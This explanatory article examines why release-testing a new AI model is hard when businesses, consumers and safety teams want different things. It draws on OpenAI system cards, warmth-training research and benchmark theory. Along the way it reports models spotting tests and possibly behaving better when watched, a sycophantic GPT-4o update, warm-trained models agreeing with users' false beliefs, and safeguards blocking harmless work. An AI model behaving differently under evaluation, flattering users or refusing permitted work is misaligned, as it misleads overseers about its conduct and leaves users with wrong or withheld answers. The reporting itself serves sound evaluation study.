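# Why testing new AI models is hard when businesses, consumers and other stakeholders expect different improvements

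## How is a new model tested before release?

Release testing is how an AI company checks a new language model before the public can use it. A language model is a program that writes text in reply to text, and people use the same model for very different purposes. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the American company's chat service, had 1 billion weekly users by August 2026. The people with a stake in such a model include a firm that uses it for customer service, a parent whose child does homework with it, a security team worried about leaks and a regulator worried about harm. Each would judge the next version differently, but the company has to make one decision for all of them, based on a finite list of tests, about whether the new model is good enough to replace the old one.

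### From pre-training to an update

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This makes it fluent but doesn't give it a consistent way of answering people, which it learns in post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for the models in ChatGPT. Trainers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt. The training procedure rates these with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely.

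A reward signal is a score for some quality of a response. The signals OpenAI lists include correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) and whether users like the answer. The weight on each signal matters as much as the choice of signals. In an invented example with two signals, correctness has a weight of 0.7 and user approval has a weight of 0.3. A blunt, fully correct answer that scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.4 for approval earns 0.82, while a flattering, half-right answer that scores 0.6 for correctness and 1.0 for approval earns 0.72, so training favours the blunt answer. Changing only the weights, to 0.5 each, makes the totals 0.70 and 0.80, so training favours the flattering answer.

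Most releases are updates to a model that people already use. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each with new post-training, and it has continued to release updates since. Of eight recent documents on *Deployment safety*, the web page that collects OpenAI's safety reports, four are updates or addenda to earlier ones. An update typically combines many small adjustments that teams have tested one by one. Adjustments that test well separately may not work well together, so OpenAI evaluates the combined model again.

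For someone who already relies on a model, the comparison with their current version matters most. A regression is a behaviour on which the new version does worse than the version it replaces. If the old model correctly answers 95 of every 100 questions about medicine doses in Spanish and the new one answers 88, that is a regression, even if the new model is better at mathematics. Whether the developer notices depends on its evaluation suite, the set of tests it runs on a candidate model before deciding whether to release it. If the suite contains 2,000 questions, all in English, Spanish dosing is a coverage gap, meaning something that matters in use but that the suite does not test. Adding ten Spanish dosing questions would hardly help. On average, the old model would get 9.5 of them right and the new one 8.8, and ten questions are too few to show such a small difference reliably, so the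 gap would remain.

Coverage is the share of important behaviours, users and settings that the test suite includes. The idea is useful, but coverage is hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of what should be tested.

### The release process OpenAI described in May 2025

A candidate model at OpenAI went through several kinds of checks, most of them before any customer saw it.

The broadest test was offline evaluation, which means running the model on stored or simulated prompts, without live users. OpenAI had sets of prompts for mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. The main advantage of offline evaluation is that testers can put the same questions to the old and new models as often as they like without putting anyone at risk. However, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release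 by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that testers need to know which harms to measure before they can write prompts for them, and that they tend to pick prompts that resemble past failures. Models can also often tell a test from real use. When OpenAI asked its model GPT-5.2 to sort the two, the model labelled real conversations as tests 5.4% of the time, and some traditional test sets almost 100% of the time. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests draw on real conversations and so avoid this problem.

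Alongside the scored tests, experienced staff spent significant time using the model in spot checks that OpenAI calls "vibe checks". These can catch faults that nobody has written a test for, such as an odd tone. But they produce the impressions of a few people who know the Model Spec far better than any customer does, and those impressions are hard to weigh against a table of good scores.

Safety evaluations tested whether the model met a fixed standard. They mostly covered malicious users seeking direct help in doing harm, but also sensitive situations such as questions about suicide or health. Models that might be at the frontier, meaning among the most capable in existence, underwent further tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those models, and models going into risky new kinds of product, also underwent red teaming, in which people inside and outside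 the company attack the model to find weaknesses. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists but shows little about how often ordinary users will run into it, and a failed attack does not prove that the model is sound. According to OpenAI, a routine update to an existing chat model would not necessarily have undergone red teaming.

The last step was a small A/B test, a live comparison in which randomly chosen users get the new model while the rest keep the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. This is the only check that shows what happens when real people bring their own tasks to the model. But the measurements are coarse, because people can like an answer that is wrong or bad for them. A small group of users may include hardly anyone in the rare situations where a failure would do the most damage.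 The test also exposes customers to any problems the earlier checks missed.

Some of these tests are launch-blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release, while others are only tracked by the developer. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests were its safety evaluations, which focused mainly on malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (stating false things as fact) and deception, but used those tests more to track progress over time than to block a launch. No test in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests, and in April 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o to the public. OpenAI then said that it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even where the evidence was qualitative, and that it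 would sometimes let volunteers try a model early. Its account does not list a decline in coding skill, or in keeping to a format that a customer's software expects, as a reason to block a launch.

Separate rules govern the most dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of capability in an area such as biology until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews one report on what the model can do and another on the safeguards, then recommends whether to deploy the model. Leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. By November 2026, the checks began well before launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the work into containment during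 research; alignment testing and close monitoring while staff use the model internally; and protection against misuse once outsiders have it.

### Reading a system card

Developers publish part of this work in a system card, a document that reports a model's safety tests and safeguards at release. A good example is OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 6 card for updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. They replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, which had been ChatGPT's model for quick everyday answers.

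The card reports how the models respond to requests for forbidden content, in text and with images, and, for the first time, how well they meet stricter standards for users under 18. It also covers simulated long conversations about mental health and tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Other tests cover prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page or email, to make it act against its user. The card also reports on the quality of health answers, the rate of factual errors, and dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the card published two months later, adds sections on whether models obey restrictions and whether they deceive users.

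An update does not always get the full set of tests. For the August models, OpenAI skipped its tests of AI self-improvement because Sol's abilities were similar to those of the version released in July. It also left out a biology test whose result could no longer change the overall verdict, and ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions of the models. These shortcuts are reasonable if the update is close to its predecessor, but the testing is partly meant to establish whether it is.

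Most of the safety scores measure the share of responses that did not break OpenAI's policy, so 1.000 is perfect. A few examples show how easy these scores are to misread.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.967 | 0.959 | No |
| Gore | 0.827 | 0.765 | Yes |
| Sexual content | 0.970 | 0.914 | Yes |
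| Eating disorders (under-18 standards) | 0.635 | 0.808 | No |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges (under-18 standards) | 0.725 | 0.865 | No |

About one in five of Sol's test replies to teenagers about eating disorders was unsafe (fourth row), but OpenAI states in the card that these scores do not estimate how often failures occur in ordinary use. It built its tests of forbidden content from difficult real conversations, focusing on cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. It did this because its older, easier tests had become "relatively saturated", with scores too high to distinguish one model from another.

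Models can fail far more often on hard test cases than they are expected to in ordinary use. For the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which covers the July versions, OpenAI replayed a sample of past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the final reply. It forecast that about 0.07% of Sol's replies would contain forbidden sexual content. On the hard cases in the August card, Sol failed 8.6% of the time. That is roughly a hundred times the forecast rate, though the two figures come from different versions of Sol. Hard-case scores are best used to compare one model with another.

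Even comparing scores within the table requires care. A difference is statistically significant when it is larger than chance in the sampling would readily produce. The table's 17-point rise on eating disorders is not significant, but its 6-point fall on sexual content is. The most likely explanation is that the under-18 tests contain far fewer prompts, though the card does not give the numbers. Scores from different cards cannot be compared directly, because OpenAI keeps changing its policies, test sets and automated graders. It therefore retests older models and reports their scores beside the new model's, and only those columns are safe to compare.

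OpenAI ran the safety tests with the models at their lowest setting for reasoning, the amount of thinking a model does before it answers, because most everyday use happens at that setting. It ran the capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit of what the models can do. The card therefore doesn't include safety scores for Sol at high effort, which is how someone might use it for legal research.

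### The model and the product around it

OpenAI runs its tests of forbidden content on the model alone, but people use a product with system-level safeguards around the model. These are protections outside the model itself, such as a classifier (a program that sorts text into allowed and forbidden) that blocks some outputs. The July card describes several layers for the GPT-5.6 family. Some classifiers monitor the internal activity of the larger models and can interrupt an unsafe answer while the model is producing it. Other checks scan certain conversations and block unsafe text in real time, and automated systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations.

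A model can score poorly on a test without users seeing the failures. Sol's score on sexual content dropped, for example, but ChatGPT applies an extra filter meant to stop graphic material from reaching anyone, and further limits for users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18. A product can also get worse for some users while the model inside it improves. OpenAI reported that its cybersecurity safeguards for the July version of Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, and acknowledged that this could interfere with harmless work. If a security engineer's legitimate request now fails as a result, tests of the model alone would not detect the regression.

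People also can't always tell from a model's name which version they are using. OpenAI tuned the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in ChatGPT's ordinary chat. Work, a separate part of ChatGPT, and Codex, the company's coding agent, kept the July version, so for a time two models, each with its own system card, had the same name.

Businesses often connect their own software to a model through an API (application programming interface) instead of using the chat app, and they write their own standing instructions for the model. They may also change protections that are fixed in the chat app. In the July models, for example, a developer could customise the rules for when a model operating a computer must stop and ask the user's permission. Each such choice creates a slightly different product with its own users and ways of failing, and OpenAI's testers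 will never have seen most of these products.

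## What do businesses, consumers and other stakeholders want, and where do their wants conflict?

Whether a new version of a model is better depends on what people used the old one for. AI companies publish a good deal of data about how people use their models, and the data show clear differences between use at work and at home. There is less data on what people want changed, because records of requests seldom include why someone disliked a reply. Evidence about preferences comes mostly from surveys, social media and the choices developers make when they tune a model.

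### What people use the models for

OpenAI sorts ChatGPT messages into three kinds: "asking" (seeking information), "doing" (wanting the model to produce something or perform a task) and "expressing" (sharing a view or feeling without wanting either). According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. Outside work, asking is the largest category. The newest figures, OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, sample messages up to September 2026. Like earlier editions, they cover only accounts that individuals manage, so they probably understate business and technical use.

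Most use of those accounts is personal. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of a large 2025 study by OpenAI and university researchers, reports that roughly 73% of messages were unrelated to work in July 2025, up from about half of messages a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), the balance has since followed past trends. Outside work, people mostly wanted practical guidance or information. At work, they mostly wanted help with writing, and usually gave the model their own text to edit, criticise or translate.

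Business traffic looks quite different, with far more coding. United Nations University noted that only 4.2% of messages in the 2025 ChatGPT study involved programming. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, coding made up about 44% of API traffic that year at Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models. Part of the gap exists because the two companies have different customers, but average ChatGPT use would still be a poor guide to what a software firm needs.

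In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of Claude use, Anthropic (2026) classified conversations by what people got from them. Work conversations most often produced a document or report (20%). Personal conversations most often produced an explanation (25%) or a recommendation (22%), and only 6% produced a document.

### What each group would call an improvement

A business that builds a model into its software wants the task finished and the result in a form the software can use. Suppose an accounting program uses a model to find the date on each invoice and is built to read dates in the form 2026-08-06. If a new version of the model writes "6 August 2026", a person would understand it, but the program may reject every invoice. The business would then prefer the old model, even if the new one reads blurred invoices more accurately. Neither company's usage data measure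 how often updates break customers' software in this way.

Businesses also need to know what the model will cost. Developers usually charge API customers by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. Anthropic found that work conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. A firm can budget for such differences if the model's replies to similar requests stay about the same length, but an update that makes every reply 20% longer adds about 20% to the bill for output.

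Developers' stated goals give a rough idea of what consumers want. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted GPT-5.3 Instant to feel less "cringe" and GPT-5.5 Instant to be more concise. In August 2026, OpenAI again promised more direct answers with less formatting, and a model that would offer helpful corrections instead of useless agreement.

Other groups judge a model mainly by the harm it might do, and even rare harm can be important. The 2025 study found that 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and feelings. OpenAI's researchers called this share "fairly small", but people were sending more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so it could mean tens of millions of messages a day. In the same month, September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to provide information about companion chatbots, according to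 The Nightly's *ChatGPT’s most searched*.

Parents' concerns have shaped OpenAI's rules for teenagers. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) describes training the model not to engage in romantic roleplay with users it believes are under 18, and not to present itself as a substitute for real relationships. Some adults want that kind of companionship. Clinicians also have their own needs, and OpenAI tests health answers for them separately from those for the public.

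### How long an answer should be

OpenAI advertised its August update with two answers to a question about whether someone could cycle across San Francisco to Ocean Beach without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant answered with a bulleted forecast and advice about mist and cotton shirts. GPT-5.6 Sol, in an answer less than half as long, predicted no rain and a headwind and suggested bringing a light layer. OpenAI calls the second answer stronger because it keeps only what the rider needs, and most cyclists would probably agree. But only the first answer mentioned an official warning about high surf and rip currents, so a cyclist who planned to swim would have wanted the longer one.

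Tests can favour long answers whether or not readers do. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health answers, grades each response against a list of criteria, and a longer response has more chances to meet them. A developer could therefore raise its score by making the model wordier. To prevent this, OpenAI adjusts the scores for length:

adjusted score = raw score − p × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

Length is the average number of characters in a response, and p is the penalty, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, for every 500 characters above 2,000. Shorter answers earn a bonus at the same rate. OpenAI estimated the penalties by running several of its models at different wordiness settings, so p approximates how many points extra length alone tends to earn. The value of p varies widely across the four versions of the test.

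| Test | Penalty (p) | GPT-5.5 Instant, raw score (length) | GPT-5.6 Sol, August, raw score (length) | Raw gain | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 50.9 (1,922) | 52.1 (1,514) | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 21.3 (1,794) | 27.1 (1,450) | 5.8 | 8.5 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 94.6 (1,919) | 95.3 (1,511) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| HealthBench Professional (for clinicians) | 1.47 | 40.7 (2,775) | 56.6 (2,894) | 15.9 | 15.6 |

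On the main test, Sol's answers averaged 1,514 characters, 486 below the threshold. This earns a bonus of 2.99 × 486 ÷ 500, or about 2.9 points, which raises the score from 52.1 to 55.0. GPT-5.5 Instant's bonus is only about 0.5 points. Two-thirds of the adjusted gain on this test therefore comes from shorter answers, and one-third from meeting more of the criteria. On the clinicians' test, Sol improved by about 16 points with or without the adjustment.

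The length adjustment sensibly discourages padding, but it does not measure how long people want an answer to be. It also rewards cutting a useful sentence as much as cutting a useless one. On HealthBench Hard, a 1,000-character answer gains 7.8 points. If it lost five points for leaving out a warning, it would still score higher than a 2,000-character answer that included it.

### Warmth and accuracy

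People who come to a model for comfort or company may want it to be warm, while those who need a correct answer may not care about warmth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests whether making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. It defines warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, came out in 2025. The version in *Nature* has almost the same figures, one more control and a more cautious title.

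The team sampled 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations that users had donated, containing 3,667 model replies. They drew equally from six types of conversation, including factual questions, creative writing, advice and refusals. GPT-4o rewrote each reply in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve its meaning and factual accuracy, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50. They then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o on the rewritten conversations. Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with its version after two passes. Human raters agreed that the new versions sounded warmer.

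Each pair of models answered the same questions: 500 on general knowledge, 500 on common falsehoods, 500 on medicine and 125 on conspiracy theories and disinformation. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points after the researchers controlled for differences between models and tasks. Their abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of these averages.

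The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user sounded sad, and was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In one example, a user who feels down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model's reply corrects the user, but the warm model's reply offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

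Standard benchmarks showed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math problems. The exception was Llama-8b, the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. On AdvBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, warm and original models refused at similar rates. A developer who ran only these three tests would have seen no reason to hold back four of the five warm models.

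Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the team also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Error rates for the cold models ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models wrote somewhat shorter replies, but after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still added 7 points to the error rate. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

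This is good evidence that one common way of making a model warmer also makes it less accurate. It is weaker evidence about the leading commercial models of late 2026, because they are newer and their developers can use more elaborate training that rewards accuracy as well as tone. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that messages combining a personal disclosure, strong emotion and a factual question may be rare. But they expect many makers of companionship and counselling apps to keep using simple fine-tuning like theirs, often on more emotional conversations.

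### Risky questions and acting without asking

A security team may want a model to refuse anything that could help an attacker exploit weaknesses, while its own engineers need answers about those weaknesses. Biologists who study dangerous organisms face a similar problem. Safety scores usually measure only one side of this conflict. For example, a model that refused every request would score a perfect 1.000 on OpenAI's main measure.

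OpenAI trained the GPT-5.6 models on additional data meant to reduce both unsafe answers and needless refusals in biology. On prompts about "dual use" biology, which has both legitimate and harmful applications, the share of safe responses rose from 0.911 for the July version of Sol to 0.945 for the August version. The model may have become better at recognising dangerous requests or just refused more often. A biologist would want to know which, but the card has no matching figure for how often the model wrongly refused legitimate questions.

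People also disagree about how much a model should do before checking with them. Anthropic rated how much decision-making users left to Claude on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, than in ordinary chat and Cowork, its product for longer tasks. Most of the difference came from people delegating more when doing the same kinds of work. A blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code.

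The choice of model does not fully explain this, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among sessions that used Claude Sonnet, a mid-range model. A clarifying question that is helpful in chat can leave an agent waiting all night for a reply. Going ahead on a guess saves time when the guess is right, but a wrong guess can do damage if the agent is editing files or sending messages.

In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, over half hoped for an economy in which people collaborate with AI on meaningful work. Just over half hoped that AI would take over the tedious parts of their jobs, so at least some people wanted both. The survey overrepresents programmers and managers, and the question was about the next ten years rather than the next release. Still, the answers suggest that no single level of AI independence would suit all of one person's work.

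### Why a gain for one group can cost another

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The same weights produce the answers for teenagers, accountants and security engineers, so training that changes the answers for one group can also change them for the others.

A toy model with two weights shows how this happens. Suppose the quickest way to make the model warmer is to change the weights in the proportions (3, 1), and the quickest way to make it more accurate is (−1, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1. This is negative, so a small step towards warmth lowers accuracy.

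If the trainers instead reward warmth and accuracy equally, the step is the average of the two directions, (1, 1.5). Its effect on warmth is 3 × 1 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5, and its effect on accuracy is (−1) × 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 2, so both improve. But if warmth gets 90% of the weight and accuracy 10%, the step becomes (2.6, 1.1) and its effect on accuracy is −0.4, so accuracy falls again even though the trainers are rewarding it.

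Real training is far messier, but the example shows why two goals can sometimes improve together even when training for either one alone harms the other. They can't if the changes that improve one are exactly opposite to those that improve the other. The example also shows the risk to any group whose wants are missing from the reward. Training for the other goals can change the behaviours that group cares about, and the reward does nothing to protect them.

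Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two reasons why warmth and accuracy might conflict. Models learn from human writing, in which people often soften the truth to be kind. People who rate a model's answers during training may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one. They propose rewarding both qualities together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might offer. They leave open whether either approach would work.

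Improvements in accuracy are the easiest for all groups to share, because nearly everyone benefits from fewer factual errors. OpenAI found that, compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, responses to financial, medical and legal questions with at least one factual error were 68% less common with the August version of Sol and 62% less common with GPT-5.6 Luna. Raw HealthBench scores also rose while answers on the main test became about a fifth shorter, which should please both patients and people who dislike long answers. Despite these gains in accuracy, the same Sol update did worse on tests of sexual content and gore.

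### When change itself is unwelcome

An update can upset people even when the developer considers it better in every way. GPT-4o, the model that had received the sycophantic update in April 2025, was still popular when OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT on August 6–7 that year and removed GPT-4o for most users. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) describes how thousands of people posted petitions and protests within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive acknowledged the complaints and brought GPT-4o back as an optional older model.

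Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with that hashtag, published on the social network X over nine days in August. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something like one, about 13% described depending on it for work, and about 6% did both. One person wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Another, who used GPT-4o as a creative partner, called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business".

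Only 381 accounts wrote these posts, and people who used the hashtag were probably already unhappy, so the study cannot show how many ChatGPT users preferred GPT-4o. Lai argues that taking away people's choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. To test this, Lai searched the posts for phrases about losing a choice and phrases about rights. This method can show an association but not a cause, and some association would be unsurprising because both sets of phrases concern choice. OpenAI responded by giving people the old model back while keeping GPT-5 as the default, which does fit Lai's argument.

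It is harder to establish whether GPT-5 was worse at what these people valued. Users called GPT-4o's successors "cold", "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had measured whether such complaints were accurate. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected comments in Japanese and English just after the switch. Some people mourned GPT-4o as a friend. Others complained about uneven performance, including one who found GPT-5 better at some tasks but behind its competitors at others.

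Over a longer period, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied 668,000 posts from 20 Reddit forums. They used a language model to classify posts as positive, neutral or negative, and compared posts from before and after each release. The average OpenAI release barely changed opinion, with the share of positive posts rising by 0.9 percentage points and the share of negative posts falling by 0.5. GPT-5, however, caused a backlash, and opinion recovered with its successor, GPT-5.1.

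Rahimzadeh and colleagues also found that the share of Reddit posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27% in late 2022 to 46% in late 2025, even though the models became far more capable. For Anthropic's models, the share fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers attribute this fall partly to Claude Code, which people felt suited the model inside it. Judging by these figures, better models do not automatically make people happier with them, though Reddit users are not typical customers, and prices or usage limits may also have affected their mood.

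Keeping the old model available gives people time to adapt, but developers rarely do it forever. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that it would end API access to GPT-4o that February.

### Separate versions for separate audiences

A developer can also avoid some conflicts by giving different groups different models. OpenAI did this in August 2026 when it kept the chat version of GPT-5.6 Sol out of Work and Codex. A change meant to shorten chat answers therefore could not disrupt a company's coding agent.

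The update also gave Plus and Pro subscribers Sol, with a slider to control its reasoning time, while free users got the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* criticised this because free users no longer had access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was still better than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users had before. Both points can be true, since the criticism compares free users with subscribers, while OpenAI's reply compares Luna with the model it replaced.

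Every additional version needs testing, and the August update left OpenAI with four models to maintain under two names. The settings add to the work. Sol's slider has five positions, according to The Decoder, and OpenAI applies different rules to adults and to users it believes are under 18, so the August version of Sol alone has ten combinations. Testing all ten as thoroughly as one would take ten times as many runs. OpenAI avoided most of that work by running its safety tests only at the lowest setting.

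Dividing users by product is also imperfect. Anthropic classified about 35% of chat and Cowork conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so even in the products where people talk to Claude most casually, most conversations were for work or study. If ChatGPT's users behave similarly, a version tuned for everyday chat will also reach many people who are drafting contracts or checking accounts. Separate versions don't resolve disagreements within one product, such as when a teenager wants a companion and a parent objects. When testers find a fault in one version, they also have to check the others for it, and the same fix may have different side effects there.

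## Why can't a single score say whether the new model is better?

A release decision is yes or no, so a company may want to combine its test results into one number and see whether it went up. Suppose the company scores two versions of a model out of 100 on four tests. The figures are invented.

| Test | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion | 70 | 82 | +12 |
| Exact format | 90 | 84 | −6 |
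| Conversation | 70 | 80 | +10 |
| Safe handling | 95 | 91 | −4 |

To get a single score, the company multiplies each of the four test results by a weight and adds up the weighted results. The weights sum to 1, and a larger weight makes a test count for more.

| Weighting | Completion | Format | Conversation | Safe handling | Old total | New total | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
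| Equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 81.25 | 84.25 | New |
| Business | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 | 87.0 | 85.0 | Old |
| Consumer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 74.5 | 81.9 | New |
| Safety | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 92.0 | 89.2 | Old |

The business, the consumer and the safety team can agree on every test result and still disagree about the release. The business can prefer the old model without holding an extreme view. If it gives conversation no weight and splits the weight left after format evenly between completion and safe handling, the old model wins whenever format has a weight above 0.4.

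### Pareto improvements and the choice of weights

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes nothing worse and at least one thing better. For a model update, this means the new model scores at least as high as the old one on every test and higher on at least one. A score that combines the tests using non-negative weights will then never rank the old model higher. But if the new model is worse on even one test, someone who cares only about that test will prefer the old one. A single score can therefore settle the question for everyone only when the update is a Pareto improvement, which the individual test results already show.

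Pareto improvements, updates that make a model better on at least one test and worse on none, are probably rare. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey of theoretical limits, notes that a choice with several criteria often has no option that is best on all of them. OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 Sol was not a Pareto improvement, since it made fewer factual errors but did worse on tests of sexual content and gore. An update can also look like a Pareto improvement only because the test suite is small, since each test the developer adds could reveal something that got worse.

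When an update raises some scores and lowers others, whether the overall score rises depends on the weight given to each, and choosing those weights is partly a value judgement. Equal weights imply that one extra point for conversation makes up for one lost point for safe handling, and no experiment can show whether that is a fair exchange.

Facts can still narrow the choice of weights, especially for a single organisation whose losses are all financial. If an unfinished task costs a firm $1 and a badly formatted reply costs it $3, the new model in the example saves $12 per 100 requests on unfinished tasks but loses $18 on formatting. The firm can work out these weights from its accounts. A developer with a billion users can't set its weights this way, because it would have to compare an accountant's lost hour with a teenager's exposure to harmful material, and those losses fall on different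 people.

Even with equal weights, the comparison isn't neutral, because the result also depends on how the company writes down the scores. Safe handling fell from 95 to 91, which sounds minor, but it means that failures rose from 5 to 9 per 100, or by 80%. Someone who thinks that a doubling of failures is equally bad on any test would compare geometric means, calculated here by multiplying the four failure rates and taking the fourth root. The old model's failure rates of 30, 10, 30 and 5 give 14.6, and the new model's rates of 18, 16, 20 and 9 give 15.1. The old model is now slightly better, even though all four tests still count equally.

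### Tests as voters

A developer might try to avoid weighting the tests by looking only at which model wins each one. The suite then works like an election, and economists have long studied the problems of elections. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent trade-offs between diversity and stability in multi-task benchmarks*, treat each test as a voter and each model as a candidate, and apply a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950.

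Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn several rankings into one overall ranking. *(Im)possibility of Collective Intelligence* (2022), which derives a similar result for machine learning, lists his four conditions. In terms of models and tests, they are:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works whatever rankings the tests produce.
- **Pareto principle:** a model that beats another on every test also ranks above it overall.
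- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two models depends only on how the tests rank those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single test always determines the overall ranking.

Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no rule meets all four conditions. Benchmarks that combine rankings usually break the third, as the invented models above can show. The new model wins on completion and conversation, and the old one wins on format and safe handling, so their average ranks are equal. Now the company adds a third model that scores 75 on completion, 80 on format, 75 on conversation and 85 on safe handling. It ranks second on the tests the new model wins and last on the other two. The old model drops to third on two tests, so its average rank is 2, while the new model's is 1.5. If the third model instead scores 60, 87, 60 and 93, the averages swap and the old model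 leads, even though neither the old model nor the new one has changed.

The theorem does not directly cover benchmarks that average scores instead of rankings, so Zhang and Hardt also studied existing benchmarks of both kinds. They found that the more a benchmark's tests differed in which models they ranked best, the more easily trivial changes could alter its overall ranking. This is a problem for developers who want to serve many groups, because a benchmark that reflects what different groups want will contain tests that rank models differently.

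Arrow's theorem does not apply to a developer comparing only two versions. With two candidates, the developer can pick the model that wins more tests, and this rule meets all four conditions. However, the rule counts a narrow win the same as a large one, and whoever designs the suite can influence the result through the choice of tests, much as they could by setting weights. In the example, each model wins two tests. If the company splits its conversation test into one for English and one for Spanish, and the new model wins both, the new model leads three to two.

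Many developers also have more than two options, such as several candidate versions or models of different sizes. Averaging the scores avoids the problem of a third model changing how two others rank, because an average of 84.25 stays above one of 81.25 whatever else is in the table. But an average makes sense only if a point on one test is worth a known number of points on another, so someone again has to choose weights.

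### How a stable average can hide changed answers

Even within one test, an average can conceal losses. Researchers who study updates call it a negative flip when the old model answers a question correctly and the new one gets it wrong. Positive flips go the other way. The change in accuracy is just the difference between the two:

change in accuracy = positive flip rate − negative flip rate

A two-point rise in the score could mean that 2% of answers improved and none got worse, or that 10% improved and 8% got worse. A customer who relies on some of that 8% would experience the two updates very differently.

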